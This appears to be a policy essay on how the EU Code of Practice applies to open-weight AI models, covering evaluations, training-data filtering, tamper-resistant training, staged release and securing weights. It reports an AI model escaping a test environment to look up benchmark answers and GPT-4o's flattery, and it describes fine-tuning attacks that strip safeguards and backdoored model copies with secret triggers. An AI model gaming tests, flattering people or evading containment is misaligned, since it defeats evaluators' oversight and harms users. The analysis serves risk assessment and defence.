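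The evidence about the model's absolute limits is weaker because the training sets were small, the tools were basic, and most of the biology tests used harmless stand-ins for the real task. Tse and colleagues say that tampering tests give a tighter upper bound on what an attacker could extract, but even a good test only shows what the testers managed, and another team might manage more.

The study would not have met the Code's requirements for a systemic-risk model, because it did not cover manipulation or loss of control, two of the four compulsory risks. OpenAI probably didn't need to meet them, because the model's training fell below the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about 7.6 × 10^24 operations even if the chips ran at top speed in the usual 16-bit arithmetic.

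### Tests of open-weight models in 2026

Most of the detailed public results from 2026 come from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They tested much stronger models than gpt-oss but modified them less.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the model's weights. One task was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so this result applies to small, poorly protected systems. K3 also scored 32% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It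 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, which the leading models did in about half the cases.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Since there are few refusals to remove, the shipped model's hacking scores may be close to those of a version with its safeguards removed, although better tools or specialist training could still raise them.

Biological risks are less well tested. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often than US models did, but the test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were right. CAISI also left the model's built-in safeguards in place and described its misuse results as a lower bound. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much a modified GLM-5.2 could help someone make a biological weapon.

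AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro from before its August release trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, and AISI got around this by asking again. AISI made no special effort to bring out the models' full abilities and says it probably underestimated them slightly.

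| Model | Tester | Weights public when tested? | Did testers train away refusals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | Wallace and colleagues | No | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Yes | No |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 | UK AISI and CAISI | No | None reported |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Much of the paper's evidence dates from 2025, so other developers may have followed since. Z.ai at least released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners for testing, then through an API, and finally as open weights. In a framework written with Concordia AI, Z.ai also says that developers should treat worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before open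 release.

### Using an older model as a reference

Appendix 2 of the Code sets out the lighter route for "similarly safe or safer" models. The company compares its model with an older one, one risk at a time, so it might use this route for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. The older model must predate the Code or have passed the full assessment. The company must also know enough about the older model's design, capabilities and safeguards, and have no other reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

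The new model must not create a materially different risk scenario. It must also score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of the dangerous ability in question, though the company may disregard minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. No other known difference between the models may materially increase the risk. If the company is unsure about the reference model, it must allow a margin wide enough to account for that uncertainty.

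A company that qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk before or after release. If the model qualifies on every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its Model Report. It may not have to publish a summary of the report either. It still has to assess the risks itself and explain in the report why the comparison holds.

Another provider's model is much easier to use as a reference if its weights are public. Under the Code, a company is presumed to have sufficient visibility into a model when it has all the information it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights. With the weights, the company can remove the older model's refusals, fine-tune it and run the same tests on it as on its own model. A rival's API rarely allows that. Weights alone may not be enough to meet the condition, because a full assessment also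 covers training methods and data, which few developers of open models disclose in full. The company could still argue that it has sufficient visibility.

#### Can earlier releases make later ones count as safe?

A developer can rely on comparison with an existing open model only within limits, as gpt-oss shows. DeepSeek R1-0528 came out in May 2025, early enough to serve as a reference. But OpenAI's argument drew on several models, with different open models coming close to gpt-oss on different tests. The glossary requires a comparison with a single model version, and OpenAI reported that no single open model consistently outperformed the others in biology. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, gpt-oss beat all three rivals by a statistically significant margin. OpenAI would have had to show that this lead made no material difference to the risk.

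Models from before July 2025 are too weak to serve as references for the strongest models of late 2026. The best newer references would be open models from signatories, such as Amazon's Ergo, if Amazon has completed the full assessment.

A dangerous open model cannot serve as a reference, because there would be reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. A company therefore can't argue that a new model is safe by comparing it with an equally dangerous one that is already available.

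Gradual drift is a bigger problem. Once a new model has been through the full process, it can become the reference for the next one, and the Code does not require a comparison with the original reference model. Suppose each release scores two points higher on a test of dangerous ability, and each company reasonably calls that minor. After eight releases, the score is 16 points higher. Small steps are common. For example, CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could reach dangerous levels this way, and recommend assessing absolute risk as well as the risk each model adds. The Code's acceptance criteria could catch the drift if companies apply them to the total risk and not just to the latest increase.

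Companies could also rely on another company's overly generous assessment. The Code requires that the AI Office has received the reference model's report, but not that it agreed with the report. If a reference model later loses its status, companies that relied on it have six months to find another or complete the tests they skipped, which is too late for any weights they have already published.

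### What changes after the test

A test shows what people could do with a model using the tools and methods of the time, but the weights remain usable for years. More computing power did little for gpt-oss in August 2025. Asking the model the same biology question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its scores. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional hacking puzzles. They thought a well-funded attacker might make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but that repeated failures would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

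Attempts are getting cheaper, though. AISI put the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, roughly a 70-fold difference. This matters when a model succeeds only occasionally. If Kimi K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, it has about a 90% chance of completing the simulated attack at least once in 22 attempts. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but a model with a low average score can clearly still be a practical threat.

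Better software around the model could also fix some of the failures that limited gpt-oss, such as poor time management, without any change to the weights. Fine-tuning is likely to improve too. OpenAI used o3 to help produce some of the training data for fine-tuning, and a future attacker could use a much stronger model.

Under Measure 7.6 of the Code, possible grounds for updating the Model Report include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use and better evaluation methods. A provider therefore can't assume that its old assessment still holds just because the model file is the same. But updating the report doesn't make existing copies of the model any safer, so before publishing the weights, the provider has to set a safety margin that allows for future improvements.

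Old weights matter only to a limited extent, because attackers usually have newer ones to choose from. Someone looking for an open model to help with hacking in December 2026 would probably prefer Kimi K3.1 Pro to gpt-oss, however much the tools for gpt-oss have improved. That would change if newer open models became harder to misuse or companies stopped publishing their strongest ones. The last powerful model without durable safeguards could then remain attackers' best option for years, and its provider would have needed to plan for that before releasing it.

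## Which safeguards still work after the weights are public?

To limit misuse of its weights in the years after release, a provider needs safeguards that work on computers it doesn't control. Most current safeguards don't, either because they run on the provider's servers or because a short fine-tuning run can undo them. The main exception is leaving dangerous material out of the training data, which has worked well for some biological knowledge but much less well for hacking.

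Measure 5.1 of the Code, in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, gives eight examples of safety mitigations. A signatory can choose among them or use different ones, but its Model Report must describe all its mitigations, explain how they meet the measure and state their limitations. An open-weight provider that relies on refusals would therefore have to tell the AI Office that others can remove them with further training.

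### The eight examples in Measure 5.1

| Example | After publication | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Survives | Every copy lacks the knowledge, though others can try to teach it |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | Holds on the provider's own service | The filter is separate software that other operators can leave out |
| Training the model to refuse or behave safely | Survives in unmodified copies | Fine-tuning can undo it, sometimes by accident |
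| Staging access | Lapses | Only what the provider learned in the meantime is still useful |
| Offering safety tools to others | Survives where others use them | The provider can't make anyone install them |
| High-assurance quantitative guarantees | Lapse for modified copies | A guarantee about one set of weights doesn't cover another |
| Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents | Hold on the provider's own service, and elsewhere if operators cooperate | Whoever runs an agent can usually remove its identifier |
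| Emerging mitigations, such as making the model's reasoning visible | Mixed | Changes to the weights travel with them, but monitoring needs someone to do it |

The guarantees hardly matter yet, because no developer seems to have produced one for a frontier model. Agent identifiers could become more useful than the table suggests. If banks and websites refused agents without one, an operator who removed the identifier would lose access to those services, even if the provider did not know that copy of the model existed.

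### Safety tools for other people

A provider can publish safety tools along with its weights. Meta, for example, offers Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers for its Llama models. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable to release, but note that anyone running the model can easily disable them.

How much this matters depends on who runs the model. A criminal group with enough hardware will leave the filter out. But most users of a model the size of Kimi K3 will go through a hosting company, whose customers can't switch off a filter on its servers. So these tools may do more good for the largest models than for small ones that fit on a laptop. Customers can still move to a host that doesn't filter, and the original provider has little control over hosts beyond its licence terms.

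Labels on AI-generated content have a similar weakness. A company can add watermarks or metadata to everything its own service produces. But someone who runs the weights locally can skip that step, as Tse and colleagues point out, and can also remove a label that the developer built into the weights. This makes it harder for platforms and fact-checkers to recognise fakes, and for investigators to identify the model used.

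Tools for potential victims are more reliable, since an attacker can't switch them off. A provider worried about its model's hacking skills could give the maintainers of widely used software early access to find and fix flaws first. The Code's wording covers this, because it refers to tools that other actors can use to mitigate the model's risks. Moonshot makes a related argument for open weights in general, that they let more organisations inspect their own software, including older systems that get little attention, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). However, fixing flaws takes time, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw.

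### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Language models acquire most of their knowledge during pre-training, and developers have found it hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training mostly leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to use it, so a little fine-tuning can make it accessible again. If developers instead filter dangerous documents out of the pre-training data, an attacker has to teach the model the missing material, which should take more data, time and skill than undoing refusal training.

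*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of filtering training data. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the data and the others on versions without text on biological topics that could help someone make a weapon.

The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and approved any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared more than 90% of the documents with very little computation. A small language model, trained on examples that experts had labelled, then judged the rest. Both stages together used less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and dropped every document that the blocklist caught,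 about one in twelve.

The researchers tested the filtered models on a public set of harmless questions about related biology, to avoid using real weapons knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this four-option multiple-choice test, so they removed the questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also ran a harder version that didn't show the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

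They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. The models still showed substantial resistance, although that much fine-tuning was more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pre-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, as a business might do for harmless reasons, didn't restore the biology knowledge.

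O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but the tests were fairly basic and the models were weak by current standards. The researchers also left virology and medical genetics out of their test of harmless biology, because those subjects overlap too much with the filtered material. A virologist using a filtered model would probably notice a difference. The Code's recitals encourage providers to reduce biological risks without unduly harming useful biomedical abilities, and acknowledge that this takes more technical effort.

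#### When the prompt supplies what the model lacks

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested filtered models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The models did well when they had the abstract. This gap is serious now that people routinely connect models to search engines and document collections.

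The researchers note that the harm may be limited in such cases, because a person who can search for the information doesn't need the model to find it. This is less reassuring when the model is highly capable. Combining ten relevant papers into a working procedure is harder than finding them, and such a model might help with that even if the papers weren't in its training data.

#### Does filtering work for larger models?

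Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in this study. Some evidence suggests that filtering works better in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested a finer method, which removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, on models with up to 1.8 billion weights. On the unwanted subject, the largest filtered model performed like an unfiltered one trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power, and the effect grew with scale. Token filtering was also ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading method for erasing knowledge after training.

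On the other hand, larger models learn more from fewer examples, so they might learn more from the few documents that a filter misses. Casper and colleagues treat this as an open question. They also report that filtering did little for gpt-oss, and suggest that its effect may depend on how a developer carries it out. Developers rarely disclose enough about their filters for anyone to compare them.

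The durability of data filtering also depends on what is removed. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering out whole fields of science can produce durable safeguards, but filtering out toxic language or a very narrow topic does not. The Code's example of data filtering is removing text that might lead a model to misreport its reasoning. This targets a behavioural tendency rather than a body of knowledge, so it may be one of the less durable uses of the technique.

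A provider that plans to publish a model's weights has to make some of its most important safety decisions, including how to filter the training data, before pre-training starts. If tests at the end of training show that the filter missed something, the provider may have to repeat pre-training, the most expensive part of the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists high costs, filtering errors and poorer datasets among the difficulties of filtering.

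### Moonshot's attempt to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills

In October 2026, Moonshot applied filtering to a frontier model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, after noticing during development that it was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the company's explanation. The general data for mid-training, a stage between pre-training and the final training, contained security-related text. The tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and its successful attempts are reinforced, included security exercises. Moonshot removed the security material from both stages and kept the general coding tasks.

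It then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores for two other open models as well:

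| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The filtering doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered K3.1 Pro had gained 57 points over K3, and the filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain. This slightly understates the effect because scores bunch up near 100%. On a log-odds scale, which corrects for that, the filtering removed a bit over a quarter of the gain.

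Filtering most likely failed here because hacking draws heavily on general skill. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, guess what is wrong, try something, look at the result and try again. Ordinary debugging requires the same skills, and Moonshot had good reason to train K3.1 Pro to debug well. The test also gave the model the source code, which makes it similar to the biology questions that included the abstract in the prompt, where filtering also failed.

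There is another possible explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training was presumably still there. A filter applied from the start might have achieved more. I'd guess—

though Moonshot's comparison can't settle it—that general skill would still account for most of the score.

Filtering seems to have harmed K3.1 Pro's ordinary coding ability very little. The model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Comparing its coding scores with the unfiltered version's would give better evidence.

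Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It says K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than closed models that have been public for at least three months. The filtering also put it below DeepSeek's open model, which it would otherwise have beaten. So the filtering probably reduced what K3.1 Pro added to the tools already available. It did not make the model bad at hacking, and the comparison doesn't show how much further training it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points.

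### Training a model to resist tampering

Tamper-resistant training starts from a model that may already have dangerous knowledge. In one common approach, the developer simulates attempts to modify the model and adjusts the weights so that those attempts make little progress. Related methods, often called unlearning, try to erase the knowledge or scramble the way the model processes it.

Papers on these defences often reported that they withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of adversarial fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that when other teams tested them, the best lasted only several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues put the limit for most existing methods at a few dozen steps.

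TAR, a safeguard that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, was tested by two later teams, who found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien's team left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run. They instead used circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material and had performed best in an earlier comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless text quickly made circuit breaking ineffective.

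The early figures were optimistic partly because researchers chose their own attacks and measures of success. *TamperBench* is a common test meant to fix this. It covers 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and nine kinds of tampering. It tunes each attack to each model so that a defence doesn't look good just because the attacker chose poor settings.

The best results of 2025 and 2026 come from data filtering, either alone or combined with other safeguards. Circuit breaking made up for a weakness of filtering by stopping the model from using biological information in the prompt. The two together also resisted several other attacks better than either did alone. But none of the defences withstood fine-tuning together with such information in the prompt, and a serious attacker could easily do both.

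Even the 10,000-step attacks each took only about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would probably cost less than $200 to rent. Processing the same number of tokens would take about 15 times as much computing on a model with Kimi K3's 104 billion active weights, so the attack would cost perhaps a few thousand dollars before overheads. OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least a million dollars when it tested gpt-oss. The study shows that filtering can withstand a cheap attack that defeats other safeguards, but not how a filtered model would fare against a well-funded attack.

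### Serving the model first and publishing the weights later

Publishing the weights is irreversible, so waiting has some value even if the company intends to publish them. The Code's examples of staged access include limiting an API to vetted users, widening access gradually based on monitoring, and withholding the weights at first.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on its apps and API on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. Outsiders therefore had at most eight business days, counting the launch day, to test the model before its weights were public, compared with the 20 that the Code considers appropriate for testing most risks. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that by 24 October, Artificial Analysis had published benchmark results that put the model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its main index. Such results measure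 general capability but provide little information about misuse.

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July, and the 11 days before that were more informative because UK AISI and CAISI published their hacking tests a week after launch. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on one benchmark of 41 tasks. AISI planned to run its usual, broader set once the weights were public, according to Import AI (2026). No government seems to have published a comparable test of K3.1 Pro before its weights came out.

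Testing after publication is too late to affect the decision to publish. A provider can avoid this by giving evaluators private access to the weights, or to a version with few safeguards, before publication. The Code already mentions suitable arrangements for outside evaluators, such as access on their own premises or on hardware the provider supplies.

A few days of public use may be enough to catch faults that many ordinary users run into. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If it had published the weights with the update, the faulty version would still be in circulation.

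Other problems take longer to appear. K3 drew scrutiny in August 2026 because it had escaped from a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. By then its weights had been public for days or weeks. Delaying the release of the weights by a few months would have given Moonshot a chance to investigate this first. It would also have given users time to build better tools around the model, patterns of misuse time to show up in the service's logs, and defenders time to fix some of the flaws the model could find.

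A period of API access before the weights are released can't show a provider everything, however long it lasts. If the service doesn't offer fine-tuning, users can't modify the model, so the provider learns little about what people will do with modified copies. Serious attackers may also prefer to wait until they can download the model, because nobody can see their requests then. The provider still has to test modified versions itself.

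Long delays put developers at a commercial disadvantage in a fast-moving market. K3.1 Pro's weights came out about two months after a closed model had reached the same benchmark score. Waiting another three months would have widened the gap to about five months, and a competitor might have published a better model by then.

When Moonshot launched the service, it also announced the deadline for releasing the weights. This is convenient for customers, but a delay reduces risk only if the company is prepared to change its plans based on what it learns. Özcan and colleagues say companies should open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can mitigate its risks effectively. A signatory could partly meet this standard by listing in its framework the findings that would lead it to postpone publication.

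Moonshot's comparison with older closed models describes, in effect, a staged release across the whole industry. If closed models have had similar hacking skills for three months, defenders have had three months to prepare using those models. AISI estimates the gap at four to seven months, which gives this argument some support. But AISI also warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The head start also won't help defenders who don't use it, including many small organisations.

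### What can "sufficiently robust" mean?

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and that pressure includes fine-tuning attacks. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them onerous. If "sufficiently robust" meant able to withstand any attack, no open-weight provider could rely on a safeguard, and the measure would forbid publishing any model that needs one.

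Commitment 5 requires mitigations to be sufficient to keep the systemic risks acceptable. The word "sufficiently" is hard to reconcile with a requirement that safeguards be unbreakable, because a breakable safeguard can still keep the risks acceptable if breaking it takes more resources than the people in the risk scenarios can or will use.

A provider could therefore state the minimum budget needed to undo a safeguard and support that figure with tests. For example, it might claim that bringing a filtered model's biology knowledge up to the level of an unfiltered one would take at least $500,000 and six months of expert work. Most researchers report the number of fine-tuning steps, which is a poor substitute because the cost of a step varies with model size and the amount of data per step.

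The hard part is choosing which attacker to assume. Novices can download versions that experts have modified, so the assumed attack budget has to reflect the best-resourced group that would both modify the model and share the result. This standard is demanding, and current evidence for filtering covers only attacks that use few resources. The budget also needs a generous margin because attacks require fewer resources over time.

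The provider doesn't need a robust safeguard if the capability is already low, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss. Data filtering can help a stronger model reach the same position by lowering the capability itself. The provider should then test the filtered model after determined fine-tuning and with relevant documents in the prompt, since filtering is weakest under these conditions.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills fit neither approach well. The model solves 81% of exploit tasks, so its capability isn't low, and Moonshot has not estimated the cost of restoring the rest. Moonshot's best argument is that stronger tools were already available, but that is about how much risk the model adds, not how robust its safeguards are. If Moonshot had signed the Code, it would also have had to persuade the AI Office that the total risk was acceptable.

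## What does the cybersecurity duty protect if the weights will be published?

To measure the effect of its filtering, Moonshot trained a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that kept the security material. Anyone who stole that version would get hacking skills that the published version lacks. So a company that publishes a model's weights can still have other weights to protect, along with its servers, training data and next model.

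Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a systemic-risk model and its physical infrastructure. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* makes no exception for open weights. The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists dangers for providers to consider: accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, theft, unauthorised access, cyberattacks and the circumvention of safety measures. Protection should last for the model's whole lifecycle, "if appropriate".

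Commitment 6 of the Code is narrower, covering unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft, while Commitment 5 covers the circumvention of safeguards. A signatory's duty to protect a model under Commitment 6 ends when its weights are "made publicly available for download or securely deleted".

### What a provider still has to guard

Until the weights are published, keeping them secret lets the company decide whether to publish them. If tests show that a model is too dangerous to release, the company can hold it back only if nobody has stolen it. Theft would also cut short a staged release like Moonshot's.

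After publication, a company's most sensitive files are often model versions it never meant to release. Good testing creates these versions. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss by training versions of it to excel at biology and hacking. An open-weight provider that follows the Code's testing rules may therefore hold a file more dangerous than the one it publishes.

Commitment 6 probably still covers such a file. The chapter's glossary defines "model" as the relevant version or versions, as the context requires, and publishing one version's weights does not publish another's. The company could end the commitment by securely deleting the file once testing is over. However, after launch, Measure 3.5 requires it to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, if one exists. A company that needs the file for that access has to keep guarding it.

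How much a thief would gain by stealing an unrestricted version of the model depends on how the company made the published version safer. If the company only trained the model to refuse harmful requests, the theft saves a few days' work. Stealing an unfiltered version could save far more if the company filtered the training data. Filtering is the most durable safeguard available for open weights, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to protect any unfiltered version it keeps.

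Training infrastructure also needs protection because someone who tampers with the training data, or with the weights just before upload, could plant a flaw in every copy that people download. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) lists data poisoning, which is tampering with training data, among the risks that set AI apart from ordinary software.

The provider's hosted service also remains a target. Attackers could read customers' conversations, steal their access keys or quietly swap the model for an altered one, and publishing the weights doesn't reduce any of these risks.

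### The Security Goal and Appendix 4

Measure 6.1 requires a signatory to set a Security Goal, which names the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the latter as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company.

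Insider threats include disgruntled staff, industrial spies, accidental leaks and AI models that try to copy themselves out. The company must also add any other attackers it expects, given its models' current and upcoming capabilities. The Code doesn't name hostile states, but the developer of a leading model would almost certainly have to include them. A state has little reason to steal weights that it can download next month, but it might well want the unfiltered version.

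Appendix 4 lists the defences in five groups:

| Group | Examples | Use to a provider that plans to publish |
|---|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor login, email filtering, software updates | Protects training, the hosted service and the account used to upload the weights |
| Storage of unreleased weights | A register of every copy, encryption, restricted access to data centres | Needed until publication, and afterwards for versions kept back |
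| Software with access to unreleased weights | Approved users and programs only, code reviews, limits on output rates | Same as for storage |
| Insider threats | Background checks, sandboxes around models, checks for tampered training data | Checks on data are especially valuable, since a planted flaw would reach every copy |
| Assurance | Outside reviews, simulated attacks, bug bounties, intrusion monitoring | Useful for as long as the company has something to guard |

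A signatory can replace a listed defence with another that achieves the same objective, and can phase defences in as a model becomes more capable. Commitment 6 makes no exception for weights that a company plans to publish, so the company has to guard them fully until the upload, even if the release date is already public. This is reasonable, because a company that relaxed its security early would find it harder to change its mind about publishing.

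Security priorities should be different for open weights than for a closed model. The register of copies helps the company keep track of test versions, which researchers may have stored in several places. Background checks under Appendix 4 cover people who can write to the weights as well as those who can read them. Write access is the greater worry in the last days before publication, because a thief would get the weights only slightly early, while someone who tampered with them could affect every user.

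The company must describe its Security Goal and defences in the Model Report, and explain how far they match international standards or guidance, such as a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on securing model weights. If the company publishes the weights at launch, the AI Office may not receive this description until the same day. By then the description is mainly useful for judging how well the company will protect its next model.

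The AI Office was lenient about these defences at first. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives Commitment 6 as its example of a commitment that signatories might need time to implement. The Commission limited that allowance to the first year.

### How one open release can exempt other models

Even if a company keeps a model's weights private, the model is also exempt from Commitment 6 if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

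Suppose three companies are each guarding the weights of a systemic-risk model under the Code. The company behind model A has filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, and today it publishes the weights. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Weights | General ability | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Published today | 80 | 80 | 30 |
| B | Private | 55 | 50 | 25 |
| C | Private | 60 | 55 | 65 |

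Commitment 6 stops applying to model A because its weights are public. It also stops applying to model B, which scores lower than A on everything, even though B's owner had no part in the release and has no plans to publish B. The commitment sets no waiting period for the exemption and no procedure for claiming it. The exemption is also unlikely to lapse, since nobody can take A's weights back. B's owner will probably keep protecting the model for commercial reasons, but the Code no longer requires it to.

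Model C is harder to classify because it is weaker than A in general ability and hacking but much stronger in biology, and the Code doesn't explain how to rank models with mixed strengths. If the ranking uses a simple average of the three scores, C is inferior, at 60 against 63, and its owner could leave it unguarded despite its greater skill in biology. If a model has to be weaker in every dangerous ability to count as inferior, C stays under the commitment.

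The stricter reading fits the Code better, because Commitment 6 is meant to keep the risks from theft acceptable and stealing C would give the thief something new. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8 through the ordinary meaning of its words, the surrounding text and its purpose, giving weight to proportionality and to keeping the rule effective. The same method can be applied to Commitment 6.

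The surrounding text already contains a possible test, the benchmark rule for "similarly safe or safer" models. That rule covers the dangerous ability in question as well as general ability, so C would fail it on biology. But C's owner could answer that the drafters knew how to write such a test and left it out of Commitment 6.

The glossary makes clear that the comparison is between single model versions. Suppose another open model scored 70 in biology but only 40 in hacking. C's owner could not combine that model's biology skills with A's hacking skills to show that everything C can do is already available. The rule also stops a company from exempting a whole family of models based on its weakest member.

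The exemption requires the published model to be a systemic-risk model, because the chapter uses "model" in that sense. The model doesn't have to be safe or come from a signatory. Outsiders can't easily tell which models count as systemic-risk models, so the exemption is harder to apply than it looks.

Kimi K3.1 Pro probably qualifies, and if it does, the exemption could cover many closed models. On the index that Raschka used, every closed model released before September 2026 became inferior to an open one when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights. A careful company would still want tests of each risk before relying on the exemption.

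### Could the Act still require protection?

Both limits on the security commitment appear only in the Code. Under the Act, model B remains a systemic-risk model unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise, and Article 55(1)(d) still applies to it. So the Commission could, in principle, find that the provider had broken the Act while following the Code. The transparency chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act.

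A signatory is fairly safe in practice. Article 55(2) lets providers rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed the Code as adequate on 1 August 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, the Commission's confirmation covered the cybersecurity duty. The Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for using an exemption in a Code it had endorsed.

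The Act's wording also allows the Code's limits. It requires an "adequate" level of protection, and a file that anyone can download presumably needs no protection for its secrecy. This argument is weaker for model B, whose owner would be relying on somebody else's release, but it still applies if theft would add no meaningful risk.

It works much less well for infrastructure. The servers that run model A for paying customers are still part of its physical infrastructure after publication, and a break-in could still do harm. Read literally, Commitment 6 stops requiring the company to protect those servers once the weights are public, but nothing in Article 55(1)(d) suggests that the duty ends at publication. It is safer to assume that the Act still requires ordinary good security for the hosted service, and data-protection law separately requires security for customers' personal data.

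A company that has not signed the Code, such as Moonshot, can still cite the Code's exemptions as evidence of what experts considered adequate, but it should expect questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### Tampered and counterfeit copies

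Once the weights are public, there is no reason to keep them secret, but their integrity still matters because people need to know that the file they are running is the one the developer made. Altering an open model is usually legal, and many people do it openly. The danger comes from altered copies whose makers hide the changes or pass the copies off as the original.

Such copies can come from anywhere. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, points out that the French developer Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

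A bad copy can do harm in two ways. Some file formats can carry ordinary malicious code, which runs when someone opens the model. Someone can also alter the weights so that the model behaves normally except on certain topics or after a secret trigger phrase. In 2023, the security company Mithril Security demonstrated the second method by editing an open model to give a false answer about the first moon landing. It uploaded the model under a name one letter different from the real developer's.

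#### Checksums and signatures

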